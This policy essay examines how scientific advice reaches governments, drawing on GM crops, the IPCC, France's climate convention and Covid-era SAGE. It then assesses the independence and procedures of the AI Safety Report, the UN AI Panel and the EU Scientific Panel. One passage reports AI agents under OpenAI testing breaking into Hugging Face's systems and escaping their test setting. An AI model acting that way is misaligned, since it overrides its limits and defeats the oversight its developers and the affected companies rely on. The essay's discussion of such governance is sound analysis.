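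The scientific strand did not settle the dispute either. The GM maize had done better for wildlife than conventional maize, but farmers had sprayed the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to phase out. Critics called the comparison invalid, while the government cited a later analysis that upheld it. Both sides could accept every count of weeds and insects and still disagree about the right baseline. In the Fable 5 affair, people similarly disagreed about whether to compare the model with no tool or with the tools attackers already had.

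At the end of March the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), there was no realistic prospect of commercial GM crops for several years. The small groups therefore got the delay they wanted, though apparently not because they asked for it. Anyone who judges participation by whether policy matches what the public wanted would count this as a success, which is a good reason to also ask for evidence that participation influenced the policy.

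### Climate: what governments buy when they approve the text

The IPCC judges how much of global warming people have caused and how bad it could get. Governments and other organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses among them. For its sixth assessment it picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 studies and answered about 78,000 review comments from experts and governments. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so critics can check whether the authors dealt with an objection.

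The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates confidence in its findings on a five-step scale, from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. It uses a separate likelihood scale to give probabilities, but only where it can quantify the uncertainty.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
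| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A fixed scale of likelihood terms lets readers follow a judgment over time. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that human activity had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95 per cent) in 2013. In 2021 it dropped the scale for this question and called human influence on warming unequivocal. But readers don't necessarily understand the terms as intended. In a 2009 study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people reading IPCC sentences typically took "very likely" to mean well below 90 per cent, even when they had the official definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words made their interpretations more accurate.

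The scales also let the IPCC report dangers it can't quantify, though it was slow to use them this way. In 2007 it projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from the ice sheets, because the IPCC thought scientists understood it too poorly. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. In 2021 it kept a central range and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. This partly answers Pamuk's worry about advisers who leave out disasters for which there is little evidence.

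Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, though they do not vote on the long chapters. Delegates can object to any sentence, and the authors can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign academics, and negotiators can start from an agreed account of the science.

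Requiring governments to approve a summary can remove useful content from it. In 2014 governments removed figures from the summary on cutting emissions because they grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Some middle-income countries feared that such groupings would later be used to decide who had to pay for cuts. The figures contained no mistake and stayed in the longer report, but far fewer officials read it. Approval therefore tends to weaken a summary most where a finding singles out particular countries.

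Approving a report also doesn't always lead governments to treat it as their own. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and agreed only to "note" it. They had accepted the text as a fair account of the science, but not a duty to act on it. Line-by-line approval can make findings harder to deny, but it does not narrow the choice of policy.

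### The French convention: a promise about filters

President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun in 2018 over a rise in fuel tax. The technical question was largely settled. The members had to decide how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The dispute was therefore about who should bear the costs, and the case for using a mini-public is strongest in disputes of that kind.

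The organisers telephoned people at random and chose 150 who mirrored the population by sex, age, education, region and type of job. The members met over seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 and heard from more than a hundred specialists, officials, business people and campaigners. They split into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption and work. A standing panel of experts helped each group develop its ideas, and lawyers turned the results into draft legal text.

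This help made the members' proposals more precise than those of most citizens' panels, but it also gave the helpers influence. An expert who tells a group that one measure would save a lot of carbon and another very little has largely made the choice for it. The members still made some choices that many of the economists advising governments would not have made. For instance, they largely avoided a carbon tax, with the protests still in mind.

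They made 149 proposals, including requiring owners to renovate badly insulated homes by 2040, ending domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, and taxing heavy cars. Macron immediately rejected three: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, and a rewritten preamble to the constitution. He said he would take the other 146 forward.

Counts of how many proposals became law differ. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about a tenth unchanged. A later analysis from the London School of Economics found that France had carried out about a fifth in full or in an equally strong form, and about half in part or in a weaker form. The flight ban, for example, was adopted only in part, as the law of August 2021 applied it only where a train takes less than two and a half hours. Both counts give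 every proposal equal weight, though compulsory renovation, which the law didn't include, would have mattered far more than most of the others.

That is a respectable result for an advisory panel with no legal power, and GM Nation? achieved nothing comparable. Yet when the convention's members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. They probably graded it so low mainly because Macron had promised in April 2019 to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly to regulation.

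Macron's promise helped at first, because it gave members a reason to give up seven weekends and to work with lawyers on draft text. But a president can't bind parliament, and ministers were always going to consult industries and other departments. By the end of 2020 Macron was saying that the members' work was not the Bible or the Koran. He was right that 150 people chosen by lot have no authority to legislate, for reasons Lafont would endorse, but he should have said so before they started. If the government had promised only to answer each proposal in public, with reasons, it could have changed just as many of them without breaking its promise.

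### Covid-19: whose decision was it?

When Covid-19 reached Britain, the government relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership changes with each emergency. It first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. Its members had to judge how fast the disease was spreading, how many people it would kill and what various restrictions would achieve, often from a few weeks of poor data. Ministers then repeatedly said that they were "following the science".

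Outsiders couldn't check this for months because the government withheld the members' names, citing their security, and didn't publish the minutes. In April *The Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, had attended meetings, which made people wonder whether the advice was independent. The government published a list of members on 4 May and the first large batch of minutes on 29 May, more than two months after it had ordered the country to stay at home.

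The former chief scientific adviser David King had lost patience by then. On 4 May he chaired the first meeting of Independent SAGE, a rival group of scientists who met in public online. The group showed people what experts disagreed about, and it probably added to the pressure on the official group to publish. But King and his colleagues had chosen themselves, and they campaigned for particular policies, including nearly eliminating the virus. In Pielke's terms, they were often issue advocates. They were open about this, but their name suggested that they did the same job as the official body, only more honestly. If SAGE itself had published dissenting opinions, the public might have learned much the same with less confusion about who spoke for whom.

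"Following the science" also shifted responsibility from ministers to their advisers. SAGE could estimate how a lockdown would affect infections, but it had no mandate to weigh infections against schooling, jobs and loneliness. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, later told the official Covid-19 inquiry that the phrase had become "a millstone round our necks". In November 2025 the inquiry concluded that SAGE's advice had been less useful than it could have been, partly because ministers had not made their aims clear to it. When ministers don't state a goal, advisers have to guess it, and their guess shapes the advice.

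Publishing SAGE's minutes changed this. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised ministers to consider an immediate short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", but ministers chose milder measures. The minutes came out three weeks later and showed that the government had not followed this advice. The leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day, and ministers had to defend their decision as a judgment about costs. England went into a second national lockdown in November. Whether or not ministers were right in September, voters could now distinguish the advice from the decision and hold the right people to account for each.

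*Science Advice in Challenging Settings* (Patel, 2026) reviews research on how advisory systems, mainly in Europe, cope with uncertainty and political strain. According to INGSA's *Scoping review*, a summary from the International Network for Governmental Science Advice, many of these systems now face polarisation, hurried decisions and low trust all the time. If so, a government can't wait for a calm period to decide when it will publish advice, who may attend meetings or how it will record dissent. It needs to set those rules before the next crisis, while nobody knows whom they will disadvantage.

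### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Some of these lessons apply to AI with little change. A panel that calls a dangerous capability unlikely can state in the same sentence how bad a mistake would be, and officials can commit to quoting both parts. Governments can publish advice by a fixed date and record separately what they decided and why. A fixed vocabulary with numbers attached would let readers see whether experts have become more worried about a given risk since the last report. Anyone who holds an open consultation on AI can also put the same questions to a representative sample, because the people who respond are probably no more typical of the public than those who came to GM Nation? were.

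Access to evidence is a much harder problem for advisers on AI. British government vets could examine the cattle. The state paid for the GM field trials and designed them with independent scientists. IPCC authors work mostly from published studies, and SAGE could use figures from public hospitals. The UN Panel noted that developers of frontier AI largely choose what government experts see. Phillips's remedy was for advisers to publish what they know. Advisers on AI could do that and still mislead the public if a developer had shown them only its better results. They first need a right to run their own tests and see the developer's internal ones.

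Bayer could also withdraw one variety of maize from Britain and leave British fields unchanged. Refusing an AI model in one country may protect its people much less, because an attacker abroad can still use it against them. That gives governments a reason to want a shared account of the facts, like the one the IPCC provides on climate. But if governments approved an AI assessment line by line, the states that are home to the leading developers could veto sentences, and the 2014 figures suggest which ones they would remove.

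These procedures are also slow. Eight years passed between the IPCC's last two volumes on physical science, the GM trials took about four years, and the French convention took nine months. Anthropic replaced the disputed filter on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, too fast for any of these procedures. Slow procedures are still useful for standing rules, but findings about particular models need an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen the question early. Southwood's report had neither, and the death of a single cat in 1990 should have been enough to reopen its question.

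## How do the international scientific assessments of AI reach their findings, and how independent are they?

Two international assessments of AI already work much faster than the IPCC does. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) has appeared in two full editions since January 2025, and the UN Panel published its first report four months after it first met. Experts control the text of both reports, so no government can remove a sentence it dislikes, but no government has endorsed the text either. Any good reason to accept the findings comes mainly from who wrote them and how.

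### The AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the governments at the AI safety summit in Bletchley, Britain, backed a shared report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each before an international AI summit.

Bengio leads a team of writers, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They review published research on general-purpose AI and describe what it can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but they do not recommend policies. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. These nominees give only technical feedback, such as pointing out a missing study or a wrong figure, and neither they nor the governments that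 nominated them can remove a finding that the writers want to keep. The British government provides the secretariat.

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly, so the team also published two short updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

This design protects the text from governments, but a government with no say over the text can easily refuse to back it. The United States backed the 2025 edition and declined to back the 2026 one. The design also gives the chair a lot of influence. If a chair mostly recruited writers who shared his views, the advisory panel could complain but not outvote him. Readers then have to rely on the writers to report views other than their own. The writers did so in January 2025 on the most disputed question, reporting that some experts think humans losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and some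 think it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserves attention.

### The UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It must produce a summary report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add shorter briefs on single topics. The Panel can only synthesise and analyse existing research, and it may not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

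More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel, according to its *FAQ*. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended exactly 40 people, so the General Assembly could in effect accept or reject the list but not choose between candidates.

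In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Euronews (2026) reported that the United States considered the Panel an overreach by the UN. The American delegate also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*.

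The members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published their preliminary report on 1 July. They planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication, whereas IPCC authors answer tens of thousands of outside comments before they publish.

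The UN Panel's report shows signs of haste in places. Its summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives a figure of roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, with 1940 as the starting year. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this. The error is small, but it turns a finding about one country into one about the world, in the part of the report that officials are most likely to read.

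| | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | The chair leads the choice of writers; governments nominate the advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who controls the text? | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
| How does it show disagreement? | Describes competing views in the text | Claims a "broad consensus", with competing views on some topics |
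| Who pays? | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, with staff from UN bodies |
| What may it not cover? | AI that isn't general-purpose; policy recommendations | Military AI; policy prescriptions |

### What does "broad consensus" mean?

The UN Panel writes that its report represents a "broad consensus among its members" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. It doesn't say how many members have to agree before a consensus is broad. A finding that 38 members accept and 2 reject would look the same as one that 26 accept and 14 reject, though a minister might well treat the two differently.

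The most detailed criticism of this came a week after the report, from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. Their paper, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), argues that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, but smoothed them over. The resolution doesn't mention disagreements, but the Panel itself describes its mandate that way, so it has fallen short of its own promise rather than broken a rule. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* carried almost the same disclaimer in 2024. Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, was a member of that body at the time.

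The criticism is right about some topics and wrong about others. On the economy, the Panel sets out widely differing forecasts. In one, AI contributes under 1 per cent to productivity growth over ten years; in another, GDP is 5 to 7 per cent higher; and in a third, which assumes full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The Panel also explains that nearly all the disagreement in one large survey of experts was about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than whether AI would advance. It reports that some experts blame AI for recent election interference and that others contest this.

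The UN Panel gives no such range for catastrophic risk. It writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It doesn't mention that many competent people think a catastrophe very unlikely, though the sceptics and the worried experts of 2023 were furthest apart on this question, at 0.12 and 20 per cent. The AI Safety Report, which had the same chair, described that split, so the UN Panel could have too.

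Bengio seems to accept that the disagreement matters. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, he told reporters in September that people should distinguish what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree.

### Where the Panel says the evidence is thin

The Panel is franker about gaps in the evidence than about disagreement among its members. Near the end of the report it lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include:

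- whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across an economy;
- what AI will do to the number and quality of jobs;
- how far AI really raises the risk that terrorists or other private groups will cause a pandemic;
- whether the rules, codes and standards that already govern AI work;
- how millions of private conversations with chatbots affect a society over time.

It adds that most studies of AI's economic effects come from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies based on them may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

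These admissions are useful, but they come too late in the report. In a warning about catastrophe in its summary, the Panel names biotechnology among the fields where AI may let novices do harm. It states only about 35 pages later that scientists poorly understand the extent of the biological risk. An official could quote the warning without ever seeing that caution, much as British ministers once quoted the reassuring half of Southwood's finding on mad cow disease and left out the alarming half. The Panel could prevent this by attaching a level of confidence to each finding, as the IPCC does. Tucker and colleagues recommend something similar.

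The Panel did better in its first brief on a single topic, published on 21 September. The brief concerned an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (UN Panel, 2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. The Panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

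But the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for a gathering of world leaders. The press release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a sweeping conclusion for an unedited text. On the same day Joëlle Barral, a Panel member who works for Google DeepMind, told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral and the brief's drafters may agree on all the facts and differ only in tone, but readers can't tell because the Panel doesn't publish separate opinions.

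### Evidence from the companies under assessment

The UN Panel warns about developers who test their own models. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel still relies on evidence from developers, or from groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this.

The clearest example is a one-and-a-half-page box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, points out that the box's claims about Mythos come from two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in Anthropic's programme. The reference list confirms this. Anthropic gains from a reputation for building the most capable model, and Mozilla may like to be seen as a pioneer.

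The claims may still be true. Mozilla reported fixing 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and outsiders can inspect the repairs to Firefox because its code is public. It is much harder for them to check how often the model failed or how much Anthropic's engineers helped it. So the box is better evidence that Mythos can find serious flaws than of how reliably it does so.

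The criticism is also too broad. The Panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure it takes from METR, a non-profit that tests models and doesn't sell them. METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, but that is a weaker tie than Anthropic's interest in its own product. Readers could judge such differences more easily if the Panel stated, for each important claim, who produced the evidence and whether anyone independent had repeated the test.

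Labels wouldn't give the Panel better evidence, though. The resolution lets the Panel analyse existing research but doesn't entitle it to test models or see companies' internal results. If developers publish mostly favourable test results, even an honest synthesis of them will be too favourable.

### Choices that no study could settle

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the Panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers everyday harms and inequality much more thinly, without explaining why. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some prominent members. The report's contents only partly support this criticism. Of its seven chapters on particular fields, one covers human rights and democracy, another culture and children, and the security chapter also deals with the environment. But the Panel doesn't say how it chose or ranked its topics, so nobody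 can show that the critics are wrong.

Other critics object to assumptions made before any ranking. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the Panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 it dropped both phrases, and in 2024 the EU restored "designed". The UN Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording and overlook the people responsible. He attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with AI systems that behave in ways their makers didn't foresee.

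The wording could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. An official who thinks of AI as something that acts may ask why the agents broke the rules, while one who thinks of it as a designed product may first ask why OpenAI tested them in a setting they could escape from. The Panel does write elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so its definition is one-sided but not disastrous. Adding a phrase that names those who build and deploy the systems would largely fix it.

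McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, as the Panel wants, would make them more dependent on the few firms that control it. The Panel itself warns about that control. A government could build data centres at home and still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models. In his view, the Panel treats being left out of the AI economy as the problem and never seriously asks whether countries should join it on these terms.

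No study could show whether a country should value access to AI more than independence from foreign companies. The Panel took its answer from the Assembly, which told it to assess opportunities as well as risks, and linked its work to development and to closing the gap between rich and poor countries. An assumption from an assembly of nearly all the world's states has a better claim to acceptance than one that 40 scientists chose for themselves. The Panel should still state it as an assumption, and say how its findings would change for a country that puts independence first.

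The Panel also sometimes goes beyond analysis, despite its duty not to prescribe. It writes that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, and that banning all generative AI for children would conflict with its beneficial uses in education and health. It calls a UN-based forum for talks between governments and developers "one promising option", and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help. These may all be good ideas, but two of them would give a larger role to the UN, which hosts the Panel, so readers have some reason to want more argument for those two than the report contains.

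### Members' employers and the Panel's donors

A June draft of the resolution (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The final text requires full disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and throughout a member's term, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the report, which names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions.

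The UN Panel's *Panel Members* page lists members' employers. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that builds its own AI models. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same organisation. But the four who work for American companies are French, Ethiopian, German and Italian, so they don't count towards the American limit. There is also no limit on the number of members from industry as a whole, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a cap on experts with industry ties.

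The Panel's report includes a box on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In it, the Panel calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology and names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat among the models that have built up the field. Each of these companies employs a Panel member. The box also discusses the dangers of open models at some length, and nothing suggests that the three members wrote or influenced it. But the Panel doesn't say who drafted which passage or whether any members recused themselves, so outsiders can't rule out their involvement.

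Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". Such a tie is less direct than a salary from Google, and it could bias someone in either direction. A donor may want a developer to prosper, or may have funded both the developer and the researcher out of fear of AI. To judge how serious a tie is, people need to know who received how much, when, and which findings the recipient worked on.

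In the Panel's FAQ, the UN responds to general doubts about independence by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. The Panel adds that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These are real obligations, but they give outsiders little to check. A member who takes no instructions can still avoid a conclusion that would hurt her employer.

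Other scientific bodies have stricter or clearer rules. Tucker and colleagues compare three of them:

- **The European Medicines Agency (EMA)**, which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. It also restricts what an expert may do according to the interest declared, and people who currently work for a drug company generally can't take part in assessments.
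- **The World Health Organization (WHO)** collects declarations before meetings and reports. Its staff can then exclude an expert from part or all of the work.
- **The IPCC** keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them. It adopted this policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none.

The Umeå researchers prefer public declarations for each member, as at the EMA, together with a committee that can make members step aside. That seems right, because confidential review can work when people already trust the reviewers, but the UN Panel is new and has not yet earned that trust. Publishing declarations without a committee would also be inadequate, because it would disclose conflicts without resolving them.

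Applying the EMA's rules in full would remove at least five members of the UN Panel, including some of the few people who know firsthand how companies build frontier models. The EMA can partly make up for such losses by hearing someone with a disqualifying interest as a witness, who answers questions and leaves before the experts deliberate. The Panel could do the same with company researchers, since the resolution lets it consult outside experts informally.

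### Independence from governments, and their support

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a trade-off that disclosure can't remove. In it, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that an assessment needs both scientific credibility and political backing. Its findings lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but become irrelevant to policy if scientists ignore governments entirely. The IPCC manages this by giving governments and scientists separate, well-defined jobs, which is also why its reports take years.

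According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, with some say in its administration and in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance. They couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that doesn't say who should write the Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member states sets those rules.

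Tucker and colleagues said it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings. The UN says in its FAQ that they can't, that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The staff who help draft and edit the report answer to the Panel on its content. According to a UN (2026) transcript, the Assembly held a briefing about the Panel on 19 June, but a briefing gives governments much less control than a right to approve the text.

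Governments have other ways to influence the Panel. The Assembly can reconsider its terms of reference in 2027, and the Panel depends on voluntary contributions. The Panel has also written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", which is in tension with its freedom to choose its own topics. The secretariat's place in the UN is also a concern. According to Oweke, governments didn't want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, because UN bodies compete for money and mandates. That office now coordinates it anyway. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the Panel's scientific work and the secretariat, and a common funding pool so that no donor can be linked to a particular finding.

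The Panel is weaker on political backing. The 117 countries that voted for its members did not endorse any of their conclusions by doing so. The United States, one of the two countries that voted against them, hosts about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, by the Panel's figures. American officials can therefore dismiss a finding on the ground that they never accepted the Panel.

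Line-by-line approval would give the same officials a veto. A better remedy would be to invite every government to comment on a draft in writing, publish the comments with the UN Panel's replies, and leave the final wording to the Panel's members. A government that had lost an argument in public would find it harder to claim that nobody had listened. This would add some weeks, but the next annual report isn't due until the UN's dialogue on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

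### One chair for two reports

Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. This has practical advantages, since few people know the research as well and he can keep the two bodies from duplicating each other's work. But it also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate leaders.

Suppose the UN Panel and the AI Safety Report each have a 1 in 5 chance of misjudging some danger. If they err independently, both will be wrong only 1 time in 25, so a government that sees them agree can be fairly confident. If one follows the other, both will be wrong 1 time in 5, and the second report adds nothing. The truth is probably in between. The UN Panel has 38 members besides its co-chairs, but it cites the AI Safety Report at least six times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill,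 so the presence of those two points in both reports is not independent confirmation of them.

Bengio also has strong public views on AI risk and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded to develop safer AI. Under the IPCC's policy, experts who stand to gain from a finding have a conflict of interest and may have to step aside. Strong opinions are not a reason to exclude an expert, but they should be balanced by including people who disagree. By that standard, Bengio's views don't disqualify him from either role, but they make it more important that sceptics help write the passages on catastrophic risk and can publish a dissent. He should declare his post at LawZero as he would any other interest.

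The simplest solution is for different people to lead the UN Panel and the AI Safety Report once the current terms end. Until then, the Panel could cite the original studies instead of the AI Safety Report, and have people who worked on neither report review its own main findings.

### What could better rules fix?

The members could fix a good deal themselves before the next report. The resolution says so little about procedure, a vagueness Oweke criticises, that they seem free to define what counts as a consensus, publish dissents, rate their confidence in each finding, explain how they choose topics and name the drafters of each chapter. They could also publish their own declarations of interest. It would be up to donors and the UN to publish the amounts and conditions of contributions, and to move the secretariat if they want it further from UN politics.

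Such rules make it possible to check whether the Panel is biased, but they won't make it neutral. Some members will always come from a company, government programme or research tradition with a stake in its findings, and someone will always have to decide what counts as an opportunity. More openness may also make the Panel look worse for a while, because its opponents could quote the first published dissents and declarations.

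No change to the Panel's procedures would remove the limits on what it can study. Developers would still decide which of their test results it sees, unless governments passed laws to give it access. The boundary of the ban on military topics is also hard to define, because the same model can help a criminal gang or an army break into a power station. The Panel has already set aside the military side of chemical and biological misuse because of the ban. It can therefore tell governments about a model's civilian dangers but not its military ones, and only the Assembly can change that.

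## How much power should a regulator's scientific advisers have?

The UN Panel cannot make a developer show it anything. The EU Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, has slightly more power. It can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, and it can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a model. It cannot restrict a model on its own, and the Commission may decide not to act on its warnings. Some recent proposals would give expert findings legal force. The case for such powers depends on who checks the experts and how sure the experts have to be.

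### Sixty experts and a separate forum

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works, and the Commission appointed its members on 1 June 2026.

The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are much stricter than the UN Panel's. During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN Panel members who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta could not serve on this panel. The Commission must publish each member's declaration of interests, which also covers close relatives. A past job at a developer doesn't disqualify anyone, but members must declare it if people might reasonably think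 it compromises them.

Industry has seats alongside academics and civil society groups on a separate Advisory Forum, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can also hold hearings with interested parties, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. The experts can therefore learn from people who build the models without letting them help write the findings.

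The panel is less independent of the Commission. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and chooses which members work on most tasks. This is awkward because the panel may need to warn about a danger the AI Office has missed. However, members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, which is probably their best protection.

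National governments also shaped the panel's membership. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, explains that member states had to approve the regulation and used this to obtain national quotas. Each country with a qualified applicant gets one to three seats. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. Quotas may leave the panel with less expertise, but they make it harder for a government to dismiss an alert as the work of outsiders. Ten of the 60 members come from outside the EU and its closest partners. One is Yoshua Bengio, whose single vote gives him much less influence here than he has over the two international reports.

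### What happens when the panel raises an alarm

A qualified alert goes through five steps, which the implementing regulation and the European Commission's *Article 90* set out:

1. The panel must have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes the latter if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.
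2. At least a simple majority of the members, 31 of 60, must back the alert.
3. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the developer.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete.
5. The AI Office may then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes, which under the Act can go as far as withdrawing it from the market. It must tell a board of member states before it acts. Or it may simply close the alert.

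"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof. It suits an alert because a false alarm takes up two weeks of officials' time and causes the developer some trouble, while a missed danger could do far more harm. Under the cut-off formula, advisers should therefore raise an alert even when they think the danger is fairly unlikely. The standard would be much too low if an alert automatically took a model off the market.

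The voting rule is more demanding, because an alert needs a majority. If 30 experts suspect a serious risk and 30 don't, the panel can't issue one, yet 20 members are enough to support a request for a developer's documents. The European Commission justifies the majority rule by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the developer. This is partly reasonable, because customers and investors might react to a leaked alert before anyone had investigated it. But the AI Office can't respond to an alert it never receives, whereas it can close one that proves weak. A threshold of one third, with the vote count included in the alert, would probably be better.

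Another difficulty is that only the three members assigned to a task may see the documents the Commission obtains for it. If an alert relied on those documents, the other 57 members would largely have to trust their colleagues' account of them when voting.

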